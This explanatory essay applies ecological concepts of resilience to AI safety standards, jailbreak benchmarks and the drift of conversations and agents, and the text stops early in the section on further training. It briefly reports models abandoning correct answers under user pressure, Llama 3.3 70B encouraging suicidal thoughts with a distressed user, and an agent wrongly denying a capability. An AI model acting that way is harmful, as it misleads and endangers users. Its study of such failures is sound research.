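# Which Concept of Resilience AI Safety Standards Should Measure

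## What resilience means and what a safety test records

Resilience is the ability of a system to cope with disturbance. The word has long had technical uses in engineering and ecology, and it now appears in laws, technical standards and benchmarks for artificial intelligence (AI), where it describes systems that should keep working, or keep refusing dangerous requests, when something interferes with them. Even within ecology, it can refer to different quantities. CASCADIS's glossary entry *resilience* gives two: the time a system needs to return to equilibrium after a disturbance, and the size of the disturbance it can take before it settles into a different state. The writer of an AI safety test has to choose between such senses because the test must produce a number.

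An AI assistant in the control room of a power grid might read the state of the network every five minutes (what the plants generate, what customers draw and what each line carries) and recommend an action to the human dispatcher, such as rerouting power around an overloaded line. Some of the readings may be wrong even though the grid itself has not changed, because a meter has failed and shows zero or an intruder has altered figures on their way to the assistant. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025) tests an assistant in this way and reports separate figures for the fall in performance, the time to recovery and how long the grid survived.

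An engineer could measure the assistant's resilience by how far the quality of its advice drops, how quickly it recovers, how many false readings it tolerates, or how much it improves after retraining. Suppose the engineer scores its advice from 0 to 100, and it normally scores 95. With three false readings, the score drops 20 points to 75, then returns to 95 forty minutes after the meters are correct again. In a second trial, the engineer keeps adding false readings. The assistant tolerates seven, but at the eighth it gives advice that ends in a blackout. The operator then retrains the assistant on the records of both trials, and the next time three readings are false, the score drops by only 8 points, 12 fewer than before. Another assistant could do better on any one of these measures and worse on the others.

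Each of these fictitious figures corresponds to a named property. The score of 95 describes *nominal behaviour*, what the system does when nothing disturbs it, and is the baseline for the rest. A *disturbance* is any event that pushes a system away from nominal behaviour, such as noise, a fault, an attack or further training. *Resistance* is how little performance falls under a disturbance of fixed size; here it falls by 20 points. *Return speed* is how fast the system returns to nominal behaviour. *Tolerance* is the largest disturbance from which it can still return by itself, here seven false readings. *Adaptive capacity* is the ability to change so that later or new disturbances do less harm. Return speed and tolerance correspond roughly to what the ecologist C. S. Holling called "engineering" and "ecological" resilience in *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience* (1996).

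### The ball in the cup

Ecologists explain these properties with a picture of a ball at the bottom of a cup, with other cups next to it. The ball's position represents the system's state, and the cup's shape represents whatever tends to bring the system back. A disturbance pushes the ball up the side. The ball rolls back if it stays below the rim, but if it goes over, it rolls into a neighbouring cup and stays there. The cup represents a *regime*, a range of states within which a system tends to return to the same behaviour (ecologists also say "basin of attraction"). The rim represents a *threshold*, the boundary beyond which the system does not return by itself.

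*Ecological Resilience* (Gunderson, 2000) represents a system as a ball in a cup. The slope of the cup's sides determines the return time, and the width at the top determines how much disturbance the system can absorb. A cup can be steep and narrow or shallow and wide, so a system that returns quickly may still be able to absorb only a small disturbance.

*Principles for guiding future research on resilience and tipping points* (Yi et al., 2025) sets out the picture in exact form. Let *x* be the state of the system, and let d*x*/d*t* = *f*(*x*) be the rate at which it changes when left alone. The height of the landscape is *U*(*x*) = −∫*f*(*x*)d*x*, so the ball moves downhill. At the bottom of a cup, *f* is zero. After a small push, the displacement shrinks in proportion to e^(λ*t*), where λ is the slope of *f* at the bottom and is negative. The size of λ is the recovery rate. If λ is −0.1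 per minute, the displacement halves about every seven minutes.

However, λ describes only the bottom of the cup, so a small push doesn't show where the rim is. To account for the rim, Yi and colleagues use the depth of the cup, which is the difference in *U* between bottom and rim. Depth matters most when the disturbances are many small random jolts, because the typical time before the ball escapes grows exponentially with the ratio of depth to noise strength. They also warn that the landscape is an approximation. It always exists for a system with one variable, but a system with many interacting variables may not move downhill on any surface, which is a reason for care in applying the picture to neural networks.

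Resistance is harder to match to a feature of the cup. A resistant ball moves only a little under a given push, so *Resilience, Adaptability and Transformability in Social–ecological Systems* (Walker, Holling and colleagues, 2004) treats steep sides as resistance, whereas Gunderson treats them as fast return. Both readings hold under a steady push, because a steep wall keeps the ball near the bottom and brings it back quickly once the push ends. But a sudden blow can move the ball the same distance in a steep cup as in a shallow one, and then only the return differs. A tester who wants to know about both resistance and speed of return therefore has to measure each separately.

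The width of the cup is a distance, so it does not by itself show how much force the system can withstand. Suppose the rim of cup A is ten steps from the bottom and each unit of force moves the ball two steps, so that A fails at five units. The rim of cup B is only six steps away, but each unit of force moves the ball one step, so B fails at six units and withstands more force even though it is narrower. *From Metaphor to Measurement* (Carpenter, Walker and colleagues, 2001) describes such a pair of systems. It reserves "resilience" for the width and calls the force a system can withstand its "persistence". Tolerance, as the size of a disturbance, is persistence in this sense, and the engineer measures it by adding false readings one at a time. It also depends on where the ball starts. Walker and colleagues call nearness to a threshold "precariousness", and a grid assistant already working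 with two dead meters is closer to its threshold than one with none.

So far the cup has kept its shape, but it can also change. Beisner and colleagues (2003) distinguish pushing the ball from changing the parameters that form the landscape, which can alter the number and location of the cups. Noise on a meter is a push, while further training alters the model itself and so reshapes the cup, for better or worse. Adaptation also involves changes to the cup. Gunderson describes adaptive capacity as the ability to stay within a regime while the cup changes shape, and other ecologists put more weight on learning. This term is the most loosely defined of the set. The Center for Resilience's *Resilience Definitions*, a glossary from a 2016 article by David Angeler and Craig Allen, describes its current use as either indistinguishable from resilience or a subset of it. A tester can check the narrower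 question of whether a disturbance does less harm after the system has changed than it did before.

### Resilience of what, to what

"Resilience of What to What?", the subtitle of a paper by Carpenter and colleagues, has become the standard question in the field. Nobody can measure resilience without first saying which state of the system is supposed to last and which disturbance threatens it.

Carpenter and colleagues' main example is a lake among farms. The state of interest is clear water, and the disturbance is a short-term rise in phosphorus, which washes in from the land with rain or human activity and feeds algae. In a model of the lake, resilience can then be calculated as the distance between the stable clear-water state and the threshold, in units of phosphorus concentration. After a pulse smaller than that distance the lake clears again, and after a larger one it turns turbid and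 stays so. The distance shrinks as phosphorus builds up in the sediment over the years, and with enough of it the lake turns turbid from any starting point. The turbid state can also be highly resilient, which a lake manager does not want. They mention dictatorships as another example of undesirable resilience. An AI system whose harmful habit survived every attempt at retraining would also be resilient, so calling something resilient does not imply approval until someone has said what ought to last.

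The period over which resilience is assessed matters as much as the system's state. Iron axes, in another of their examples, probably helped early farming societies persist, because people could clear more forest and grow more food. Over a longer span, clearing reduced forest cover past a threshold, and fallow years no longer kept the soil fertile. The choice of scale can also mislead. A region may come through a drought only because the rest of the state sends supplies. Similarly, when a dispatcher overrules a grid assistant's bad advice, the control room has recovered even though the assistant may not have.

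Any test therefore has to name a variable, a disturbance and a period. For the grid assistant, these might be the advice score, three false line readings, and the hour after the meters return to normal. If the score recovers in 40 minutes, the assistant passes. The same assistant would fail if the period were half an hour. If the variable were instead how closely the grid's layout matches what it would have been without the false readings, recovery might take longer or never finish.

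A single recovery can be measured in several ways. In *Defining and quantifying the resilience of responses to disturbance*, Todman, Fraser and colleagues (2016), working on soils, separate four features of a response: how completely a function returns to its reference level, how long it takes to settle, how steeply it approaches its new level, and how much of the function the system delivers in the meantime. A system that climbs quickly to 80 per cent of its reference level and stops there does well on speed but badly on completeness.

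Center for Resilience distinguishes "specified" resilience, against a known or expected disturbance, from "general" resilience, the broad ability to cope with unlisted shocks. Work on specified resilience can weaken general resilience. In the glossary's example, European travel came to rely on aircraft at the expense of ground and water transport, and the ash from an Icelandic volcano in 2010 showed how vulnerable the network was. A test that names its disturbance measures specified resilience, and a high score on it is weak evidence about anything else.

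### Benchmarks, standards and conformity assessment

A benchmark is a fixed test that different people can run to compare systems. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) is a benchmark for AI models and their safeguards. A *safeguard* is a measure that stops a model from giving dangerous help, such as refusal training or an output filter, and a *jailbreak* is a user input that gets past them. The benchmark family pairs a baseline condition with an adversarial one and uses the same hazards, evaluators and grading criteria in both. The "Resilience Gap" is the loss of safety between the two conditions. In the terms above, it measures resistance, which is how far safety falls under a given set of attacks. It does not measure return time or locate a threshold.

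A technical standard is a document that sets out agreed requirements or an agreed method for checking them. National bodies work on international standards through the technical committees of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), as described in the foreword to ISO/IEC 17007 (2026). Following a standard is usually voluntary.

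In the European Union a standard can acquire legal weight. The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose, and it takes full effect in 2028, according to the October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The Act leaves much of the technical detail to standards. A *harmonised standard* is a European technical standard that gives a presumption of conformity with an EU law once its reference appears in the Official Journal. This means the authorities presume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. On 19 October 2026 the European Commission announced that the reference of EN 18286:2026, which covers quality management for high-risk AI systems, had appeared there, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). Organisations outside the Commission draft the standards,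 and the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, has pressed the Commission on how open their work is, according to European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

*Conformity assessment* is the check, before sale or use, that a product meets its legal requirements. Depending on the product, the maker or an independent body does the check, and either one needs a text that a second assessor would apply in the same way. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2009) is a standard on how to write such a text. The sentence "the system shall be resilient" is too vague to use. One laboratory could time the grid assistant's recovery while another added false readings until there was a blackout, and they could reach opposite verdicts without either making a mistake. A usable clause would name the three false readings, the score, the hour and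 the level that counts as a pass.

The need for repeatable results favours resistance and return speed over tolerance and adaptive capacity. Testing resistance takes one fixed disturbance and two measurements, and testing return speed also requires timing the recovery. To find tolerance, testers must keep increasing the disturbance until the system fails, and the result depends on how hard they search and in which direction. Adaptive capacity partly concerns disturbances that nobody has specified yet. The AI Act does not settle which property to measure because, as Tjhay and colleagues point out, it contains no method for quantifying robustness or resilience. Ecologists had the same difficulty with lakes, where the threshold is easy to find in a model but very hard to find in a real lake. Carpenter and colleagues proposed measuring phosphorus in the surrounding soil instead, which agencies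 often record already and which rises as the resilience of the clear-water state falls. A similar proxy would suit a safety standard well, provided someone had first shown that it changes with the property it stands in for.

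## How ecologists came to disagree about measuring resilience

Until the 1970s, ecological theorists concentrated on equilibrium, the point at which births balance deaths and a population holds steady. Small departures from equilibrium were much easier to analyze mathematically than large ones. Holling (1973) suspected in *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* that ecologists had inherited this emphasis from physics without checking whether it suited living things.

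He distinguished stability from resilience. Stability was the ability to return to equilibrium after a temporary disturbance, so a system was more stable the faster it returned and the less it fluctuated. Resilience, which did not depend on return speed, was the ability to absorb change and persist with the same relationships among the system's populations. He thought consistent performance mattered more for a device engineered for particular tasks under predictable conditions, while persistence mattered more for a system that keeps meeting the unexpected.

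Holling used the lake trout of Lake Michigan as an example of misleading steadiness. The catch fluctuated around six million pounds a year from 1898 to 1940, rose for four years, and then collapsed. By the 1950s the trout were close to extinction. The probable trigger was the sea lamprey, a predator that had spread through the lakes after a canal was built, although lampreys were still scarce at the time. Holling concluded that fishing had gradually reduced the extra losses the trout could absorb, over a long period with no obvious sign of trouble. He thought something else would have set off the collapse if the lamprey had not.

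Holling (1973) used the spruce budworm, an insect that attacks fir and spruce, as the reverse case. Eastern Canada has had six budworm outbreaks since the early 1700s, and the insect is extremely rare between them. An outbreak needs both mature fir and a run of unusually dry years. It kills most of the mature fir but less of the spruce and none of the birch, both of which the fir would otherwise crowd out. Young fir then grows back. Budworm numbers swing enormously, yet the forest keeps its mixture of trees, and Holling called it highly resilient because of that instability.

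He also proposed two measures of resilience, which in terms of the ball and the cup are the area of the regime and the height of the lowest point on its rim. He admitted that both require an immense knowledge of the system, which ecologists seldom have. He suggested instead estimating a population's chance of extinction from the mean and variance of its numbers across many sampled areas. Ecologists therefore had a clear definition of tolerance but still no practical way to measure it in the field.

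### Pimm's definition and the missing threshold

Stuart Pimm used "resilience" to mean return speed, which Holling had classed as stability. In a 1984 review, Pimm tried to sort out the terms then in use. Ecologists had reached opposite answers on whether complex ecosystems are more stable than simple ones, largely because they meant different things by "complexity" and "stability". The ecologist O'Neill recalls Pimm pointing out that changing the definitions can change the conclusion. In a later blog post, *Words*, Pimm wrote that if you pick one meaning of stability and one of complexity, the odds are even that the two rise together. His *The Balance of Nature?* (1991) treats resilience as one of five kinds of stability, alongside variability, persistence, resistance and stability in the strict sense.

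His definition is attractive because it leads directly to a measurement. Let *y* be the displacement from equilibrium and *k* the recovery rate (the size of λ in the earlier formula), so that d*y*/d*t* = −*ky*. The time *y* takes to fall to a fraction *q* of its starting value is then *T* = ln(1/*q*)/*k*. If *k* is 1 per year, *y* falls to a tenth of its starting value in 2.3 years, however large the original displacement was.

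Ludwig, Walker and Holling (1997), in *Sustainability, Stability, and Resilience*, objected that this holds only for a system without thresholds, or for very small disturbances. Their appendix, *Return times and resilience*, works out what happens otherwise. A simple equation of the kind they use puts a threshold at a distance *a* on either side of equilibrium: d*y*/d*t* = −*ky*(1 − *y*²/*a*²). For a starting displacement *y*₀ smaller than *a*, the return time becomes

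*T* = (1/*k*) [ln(1/*q*) + ½ ln((1 − *q*²*y*₀²/*a*²)/(1 − *y*₀²/*a*²))].

The first term is Pimm's. The second is almost zero after a small push and grows without limit as *y*₀ approaches *a*. With *k* again at 1 per year, *y* takes 2.3 years to fall to a tenth of *y*₀ if it starts one-tenth of the way to the threshold, 3.1 years if it starts nine-tenths of the way, and 4.3 years if it starts 99 per cent of the way. An ecologist who applies only small pushes will therefore measure 2.3 years whatever the value of *a*.

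The year before, in the essay that named engineering and ecological resilience, Holling had identified what divides them. If a system has only one stable state, or if an engineer can design it to have only one, then the only possible measures are those taken near equilibrium, such as return time. If it has several, it also matters how large a disturbance it can tolerate before moving from one to another. This explains the disagreement well because it makes the choice of measure depend on the system rather than on the definition of a word. Ecologists studying a system with several states still have reason to measure return speed, but they also need to measure tolerance. When a single state always draws the system back, tolerance is infinite and there is no point in measuring it.

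### Whether suppressing variation lowers tolerance

Holling also argued that managers who suppress natural variation to get a steady yield of timber or beef inevitably reduce an ecosystem's tolerance of disturbance. If he was right, a good score for constancy could be a sign that this tolerance has fallen.

His 1996 essay draws one case from the semi-arid grasslands of east and south Africa. Wild herbivores used to graze them in intense bursts, with periods of recovery in between. One group of grasses had deep roots and survived both grazing and drought. The other grew more efficiently and attracted more grazers, but kept most of its mass above ground, where drought could kill it. Each burst of grazing set back the productive grasses and gave the hardy ones an advantage for a time. Ranchers then stocked the land with cattle at a steady, moderate density. The productive grasses took over and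 the land yielded more, but it lost hardy grasses and some of its capacity to hold water. After that, a drought could turn the grassland into shrubland.

It is believable that the bursts of grazing protected the grassland by keeping drought-resistant plants in it. But that mechanism is quite specific, and the case is weaker evidence about variation in general, because ranching changed the animals as well as the timing of the grazing, and may have changed the total amount. In a model by Ludwig and colleagues, raising the number of cattle is enough to make the grass collapse and let woody plants take over, so overgrazing can push a grassland across a threshold even if the grazing still comes in bursts.

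There is also some doubt about whether shrubland is a second stable state. Holling's best evidence, in his 1973 discussion of rangeland in the western United States, was a 17-year experiment on grazing intensity. Once trees had grown large and dense enough to use most of the moisture, removing the cattle did not bring the grass back. This is what one would expect from a threshold, but 17 years may be too short to distinguish a permanent state from a slow recovery. In one version of the model by Ludwig and colleagues, a brief period of grazing makes the grass collapse quickly and return slowly, so anyone watching for only a short time would mistake the woody phase for an equilibrium.

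The budworm supplied a second case. During the 1950s and 1960s, foresters in eastern Canada sprayed the insect with insecticide. Spraying kept trees alive and protected the pulp and paper industry, which built more mills. It also left moderate infestations and partly eaten foliage over larger and more uniform areas. In the early 1970s Holling judged that the forest had become vulnerable to a worse outbreak than anyone had seen. The crisis he describes in 1996 was a shortage of wood rather than an outbreak. Oil prices and public pressure made spraying more expensive, ageing stands deteriorated under persistent insect damage, and an inventory in the late 1970s found too little wood to supply the mills. New Brunswick then rewrote its forest law. This is good evidence that spraying made the industry dependent on continued spraying, but it doesn't show that the forest had crossed a threshold.

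Ecologists also dispute the biology. *Measuring resilience is essential to understand it* (Pimm, Donohue and colleagues, 2019) cites a detailed 1984 analysis in which T. Royama rejected the idea that the ecosystem flips between very low and very high budworm numbers. Ludwig and colleagues had built a model with such a flip. It reproduces the long cycles well, but they conceded that nobody knew enough about any of their example systems to justify a full model statistically. Pimm and colleagues raise a similar doubt about fish. A stock that fails to recover after a collapse may still be under pressure from fishing, including accidental catches, or may have evolved. Holling had treated several Great Lakes stocks as having moved to a new regime because they stayed low after fishing eased, but any remaining fishing could have kept them low.

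Holling's third case, from physiology, had numbers for tolerance, measured as the range of internal body temperatures an animal can survive. The range is about 40 degrees Celsius for cold-blooded land animals, which experience the greatest swings, about 30 for cold-blooded aquatic animals, which the water shields from some of the variation, and about 20 for birds and mammals, which regulate their temperature closely. As Holling expected, animals that experience less variation tolerate a narrower range.

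The three large groups being compared differ in many other ways. The cause could also run in the opposite direction, since an animal that can survive only a narrow range of internal temperatures has to regulate closely. The result also depends on where one measures, because a mammal tolerates less variation inside its body than a lizard does but can stay active in weather that would stop the lizard. Holling himself raised the counterexample that birds and mammals flourish even though they keep their bodies close to a lethal temperature and use ten times as much energy on metabolism as cold-blooded animals. He attributed their success partly to having five overlapping mechanisms of temperature control, from evaporative cooling to metabolic heat, none of them especially efficient alone. His conclusion therefore applies only to the regulated part of the system and leaves open what happens to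 the whole.

Broader support comes from K. E. F. Watt's analysis of thirty years of records on every major forest insect in Canada, which Holling reports in his 1973 paper. Populations in extreme climates fluctuated widely but survived the extremes, while those in milder regions were more constant but coped less well with a chance spell of bad weather. But Holling attributed this pattern to evolution. Populations with a long history of harsh weather may have become hardy because of it, so a manager can infer little from this pattern about what a few decades of control will do to an already hardy population.

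These cases support the claim that suppressing variation can lower a system's tolerance when the variation was keeping its defences in place, as the bursts of grazing did for the drought-resistant grasses. They don't support Holling's stronger claim that it "inevitably" does. Holling was more cautious in 1973, when he called his sample of field examples "inevitably biased" and acknowledged that some badly disturbed systems had recovered completely.

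### The confusion of terms and the arrival of adaptive capacity

By the late 1990s the vocabulary had become a research topic. Grimm and Wissel (1997), in *Babel, or the ecological stability discussions*, compiled an inventory of the terminology and a guide to avoiding confusion. One of their tests checks whether a statement about stability in general has been drawn from a particular stability property in a particular ecological situation. They thought this would separate the scientifically valuable content of a claim from the desire to generalise. Holling's "inevitably" fails the test, as does calling a whole ecosystem resilient after timing one species' recovery from one cold winter.

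*Methods and metaphors in community ecology* gives another rule of thumb, which is to distrust any definition that settles an important empirical question by definition alone. Both camps risk this mistake. If "resilient" means only that a system persists, the claim that resilient systems persist can never be false. Holling's two geometric measures avoid this problem, since an ecologist could in principle measure a regime first and then wait to see whether the system lasts. Defining resilience only as a quick return lets an ecologist call a system resilient without checking for a threshold.

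By 2000 ecologists had a third property to argue about. Gunderson observed that both existing definitions implicitly treated resilience as fixed, whereas regimes change. His clearest example is the Everglades, the wetland in southern Florida. For about 5,000 years its marshes held very little phosphorus, and sawgrass and wet prairie covered much of them. In the late 1970s and early 1980s cattail took over large areas downstream of farmland. Phosphorus had been building up slowly in the soil, and when a fire, drought or freeze disturbed the plants, cattail replaced them. Fires there return every 10 to 20 years, while phosphorus in the soil turns over on the scale of centuries. The marsh had absorbed many such fires before, but its tolerance had changed, so a measurement taken decades earlier would no longer have applied.

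Gunderson used "adaptive capacity" to mean the ability to stay within a changing regime, but elsewhere in his review he used it for the processes that modify resilience, and in the conclusion for robustness against changes in resilience. These meanings differ in substance. For example, phosphorus counts as one of the processes because it modifies a marsh's resilience, but that doesn't give the marsh an ability. Gunderson gave no unit for any of the three. He also reported that the older question of whether alternative stable states exist was still open, and that some ecologists doubted they occur in places people have not touched.

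### The exchange of October 2019

Quentin Grafton and colleagues reopened the argument in the journal *Nature Sustainability*. They saw that researchers and decision-makers had no shared understanding of resilience and that environmental managers rarely put it into practice. They proposed describing it by at least three characteristics, the "three Rs" of resistance, recovery and robustness. They used "recovery" to mean return speed and "robustness" to mean the range of disturbance a system can withstand. The scheme is useful to managers because they can ask about each characteristic separately without first resolving fifty years of theory.

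Two groups of ecologists published replies, and they found opposite faults. Pimm and colleagues welcomed the proposal but complained that it gave neither concrete examples of the measures in use nor units for them. They used share prices to illustrate the difficulty. The Dow Jones index fell 14 per cent after the terrorist attacks of 2001 and 23 per cent after the crash of October 1987. If an analyst times the full recovery, the 1987 market has a larger loss to make up, so the figure mixes resistance with return speed. They suggested timing the recovery of half the loss instead, as physicists do with the half-life of a radioactive substance. The index recovered half its loss in seven trading days in 2001 and in 85 days after the 1987 crash.

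The choice of variable matters just as much. In a diverse plant or animal community, a shock may barely change the total mass of living things but greatly change the mix of species, so the community is resistant by one measure and not by the other. Long records also rarely show a steady level, a shock and a return to that level. Pimm and colleagues plot an index of woodcock shot in the United Kingdom since the nineteenth century, which spikes in the exceptionally cold winter of 1962–63 but has no clear equilibrium before or after. The longer such a series runs, the more it varies. Many field methods nevertheless assume that an undisturbed ecosystem would stay in one static state. Where no such state is visible, Pimm and colleagues recommend measuring variability over a stated period. This requires neither a distinct shock nor a baseline, but it again combines resistance and return speed in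 one measure.

They object most strongly to thresholds. They accept that thresholds can exist, and they cite the Arctic, where melting ice exposes darker ground that absorbs more heat and causes more melting, a process whose physics is well understood. For ecosystems in general they consider the evidence limited, and they note that ecologists contest some of the standard examples, including semi-arid vegetation and shallow lakes. Even where a threshold exists, nobody can locate it in advance without models and experiments, so a definition of resilience that depends on thresholds may give a manager nothing to measure.

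Allen, Angeler and colleagues replied from Holling's side in *Resilience reconciled*. They consider it "insufficient" to measure resilience purely as a rate when managing systems of people and nature, and potentially dangerous, because it suggests that people can severely degrade a system and it will still eventually recover. They think the three Rs are appropriate only where no critical thresholds separate fundamentally different states. They give the example of a lake that has already turned turbid. A manager who thinks in terms of recovery will stop the pollution and wait, while one who thinks in terms of regimes will have to decide whether to force the lake out of the turbid state or spend the money elsewhere. They also point out that American environmental laws of the late 1960s assumed that ecosystems would return to equilibrium once the harm stopped. That worked in some cases, such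 as improving water quality, but much less well for many coral reefs.

Allen and colleagues have the stronger argument about what can be learned from a recovery rate. The calculation with the distance *a* supports the same conclusion, and no refinement of the half-life will change it. They are less convincing about how often this matters, because they call critical thresholds "very common" without giving a count or answering the doubts about individual cases. They are also rather hard on the three Rs. They define robustness as the range of disturbance a system can withstand, which is close to tolerance. Their objection is that the three Rs leave out learning and adaptation, as well as the abrupt change that follows when a disturbance exceeds that range.

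The two replies are closer than their tone suggests. Allen and colleagues accept the simpler measures where there are no thresholds, and Pimm and colleagues accept thresholds where someone has demonstrated the feedback behind them. They disagree about systems where nobody knows whether a threshold exists. Ludwig and colleagues had already argued that a prudent decision-maker should take plausible thresholds into account before the evidence is complete, because relying on a hypothesis merely because it is convenient can end in disaster. Pimm and colleagues see a danger in that too, at least for global thresholds, because policymakers who believe in a limit that nobody has measured may treat everything short of it as safe and delay acting.

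## Which AI systems have a state to return to

Holling and Pimm disagreed about what to measure when a system returns, but both had in mind systems whose state changes over time. Many AI systems have no such state. A language model's behaviour depends on numerical weights, which developers set during training. If the weights are fixed and the model keeps no memory between requests, its answer depends only on the current prompt and some random sampling. A corrupted prompt may produce a bad answer, but it doesn't affect the answer to the next prompt. The formula d*x*/d*t* = *f*(*x*) doesn't apply to such a model because there is no changing state *x*. The model can resist a disturbance or fail under it, but it has no earlier state to return to, so a fixed attack on a single prompt measures only resistance.

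A tester could easily miss this with the grid assistant. If the assistant judged each set of readings separately, its advice would return to normal at the first clean reading, at most five minutes later. A forty-minute recovery means something stored the effect of the false readings, perhaps the assistant's log of the past hour, or the grid itself after a dispatcher rerouted power on bad advice. The tester has to find out what stored the effect, because the return time describes that part of the system.

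One formal check for memory is to measure *hysteresis*, the dependence of a system on the path it has taken. *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026) does this for an agent with a numerical mood score, by summing the differences between the score's path down and its path back up. A sum of zero is supposed to indicate a process without memory. But the formula as written also gives zero for a score that falls and rises at the same steady pace, so the check can miss memory.

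Five kinds of AI system do carry a state forward, and the terms mean something different for each.

| Level | What holds the state | Disturbance | Return | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long conversation | The transcript | Pressure or confusion from a user | Answers like those in a fresh conversation | The point past which normal conversation no longer restores them |
| Agent at work | Transcript, notes, files, tool results | Misleading results, lost instructions, hours of accumulated material | The agent's original conduct on the same task | The point past which it needs a restart or outside correction |
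| Weights under further training | The weights | Training on new data | Earlier behaviour, after corrective training | The amount of change at which behaviour shifts abruptly |
| Deployed service | Model version, filters, stored data, staff | An outage, an attack or a faulty update | Normal service | A loss that the operators cannot reverse |
| Society that uses AI | Skills, institutions, reliance on suppliers | Failure or misuse of a widely used system | The earlier level of some essential function | The point past which people can no longer restore it |

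Showing that a system has a regime is harder than showing that it has a state. An experimenter has to disturb the system, stop, and see it return after small disturbances but settle somewhere else after large ones. If the disturbance never stops, the experiment shows only how the system behaves while it is being disturbed.

### Conversations

A chat model rereads the transcript before each answer, so the transcript acts as its memory even though the weights never change. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026) tested whether answers return to normal after a user stops pressing a false claim. A simulated user argued with growing insistence for one wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, then asked the model to ignore the argument and answer factually. The test used seven open-weight models and 500 questions from each of two question sets, which makes fourteen pairs of model and question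 set.

On difficult questions from many fields, Mistral-7B gave the wrong answer an average probability of 0.09 in a clean conversation, 0.92 under pressure and 0.75 after being asked to start afresh. On questions about common misconceptions, the corresponding figures for Qwen2.5-7B were 0.10, 0.93 and 0.11. By a strict criterion, asking the model to start afresh restored clean behaviour in 2 of the 14 pairs, replacing the transcript with a neutral summary restored it in 11, and deleting the pressure restored it in all 14.

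The false claims were still in the transcript, and the models reread them before every answer, so the disturbance had not ended. The results therefore don't show that the pressure had pushed most of the models into another regime. Shnaidman also removed the pressure piece by piece in five pairs where much of its effect had remained. The excess probability of the wrong answer fell from 0.46 to 0.41 without the most insistent turn, to 0.28 with only the weakest pressure left, and to practically zero with none. The models seem to have been responding to the amount of pressure still in the transcript. Deleting all of it was also almost certain to remove the effect, because a model then gets almost the same input as in the clean conversation.

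A conversation can also change a model's general manner. Developers train chat models to play a helpful assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured how far three models moved away from that character. They recorded the models' activations (the numbers a network computes on the way to an answer) as they played 275 roles, and found a direction that separates the assistant from characters such as ghosts and bards. Other AI models then played the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. The three models stayed close to the assistant when they helped with code or writing, but moved much further away in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B came to encourage suicidal thoughts.

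Lu and colleagues infer that a model's position along this direction depends mostly on the user's latest message rather than on where the model was before. That message's content explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in where the next response fell, but only 10 per cent of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous response. This explanation is simpler than a ball rolling out of its cup, and if it is right, the character would come back as soon as the user asked for help with a spreadsheet. The regression can't settle this because the message was its only predictor. Changing the subject in mid-conversation would be a more direct test.

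Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, claim to have found a restoring force. They measured *D*, the divergence between a model's word probabilities and those of a reference model, GPT-4.1, and fitted its change from one turn to the next as Δ*D* = *a* + *bD*. A negative *b* means that large divergences tend to shrink, and −*a*/*b* is the level where drift settles. For Llama 3.1 8B that level was 20.4, or 17.6 when they inserted reminders of the user's goal. The levelling off is a useful finding, since one might expect drift to grow throughout a conversation. But the negative slope is weak evidence that the model has a state it returns to, because a system with no memory would also produce one. If *D* at each turn were an independent draw from one distribution, the fit would give *b* = −1 and an equilibrium equal to the average, even with nothing pulling the model back.

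Conversations between models are a better example. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of identical models debate 20 controversial topics, mostly for 20 turns. The debates started out similar and moved towards end regions characteristic of each model, and selected runs repeated with new random seeds ended in comparable places. They call these regions "attractor-like" by analogy. To measure how separate the regions are, they divide the average squared distance between a model's end points and those of the nearest other model by the spread of the model's own end points, and they take any value above 1 as a sign of separation. But this ratio can never fall below 1, and two identical clouds of points would score 2. Four of the eight models scored below 2.

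They also tried a disturbance by pairing different models. The partners' end points were on average 24 per cent closer together than when each model debated itself. Because the partner kept pushing until the last turn, the test didn't show whether a model would have gone back once left alone. The most striking candidate for a regime comes from earlier work. Ko and Geiping recall that in 2025 Anthropic described a "spiritual bliss" state in Claude Opus 4, in which over 90 per cent of conversations between two copies moved from philosophy through mutual gratitude to an exchange of symbols. An attractor would produce such regular convergence, but the convergence doesn't show how large a disturbance the state could withstand.

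### Agents at work

An agent is a model that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a file editor. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 long sessions, most of them software work, from 29 donors. They copied a session partway through, asked the copy an unrelated question and then discarded it, so that the question could not affect the original session. For comparison, they asked the same model the same question after meaningless filler of equal length. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how well it kept to the usual assistant manner. In one representative session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower than after filler. The change can be mild. For example, a model that normally replies that it has no preferences may name Python as its favourite programming language.

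The drift was often present at the first point measured and did not build up steadily, so there is no sign of a threshold that agents approach over hours of work. It also didn't go away by itself. Summarizing an overlong transcript, as coding agents do, did not reliably remove it. One short exchange that reminded the model of its role and demonstrated the expected style removed it in nearly all the models measured. Control exchanges suggest that this worked by changing the tone in general rather than by restoring a particular identity.

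A full reset would erase an agent's work, because the transcript that changes its manner also holds that work. When models continued the same task, the real transcript improved their tool use, which Ding and colleagues attribute to the retained context. In ordinary chat, the transcript made some models break formatting instructions and write much longer answers.

The default assistant can be the wrong state for an agent with an assigned persona to return to. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) describes agents that revert to a default identity. After an ordinary greeting, one of them denied that it could communicate with the user through the chat service Discord. The experiments check separately whether such an agent has resumed normal conversation and whether it has resumed its persona, because a smooth conversation could hide the loss of the persona.

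### Weights under further training

Weights change only during training. Without it, *f* is zero everywhere and the landscape is flat. Training creates a slope, which differs with each new dataset. Return at this level always requires retraining, so researchers measure it in examples or training steps instead of minutes.

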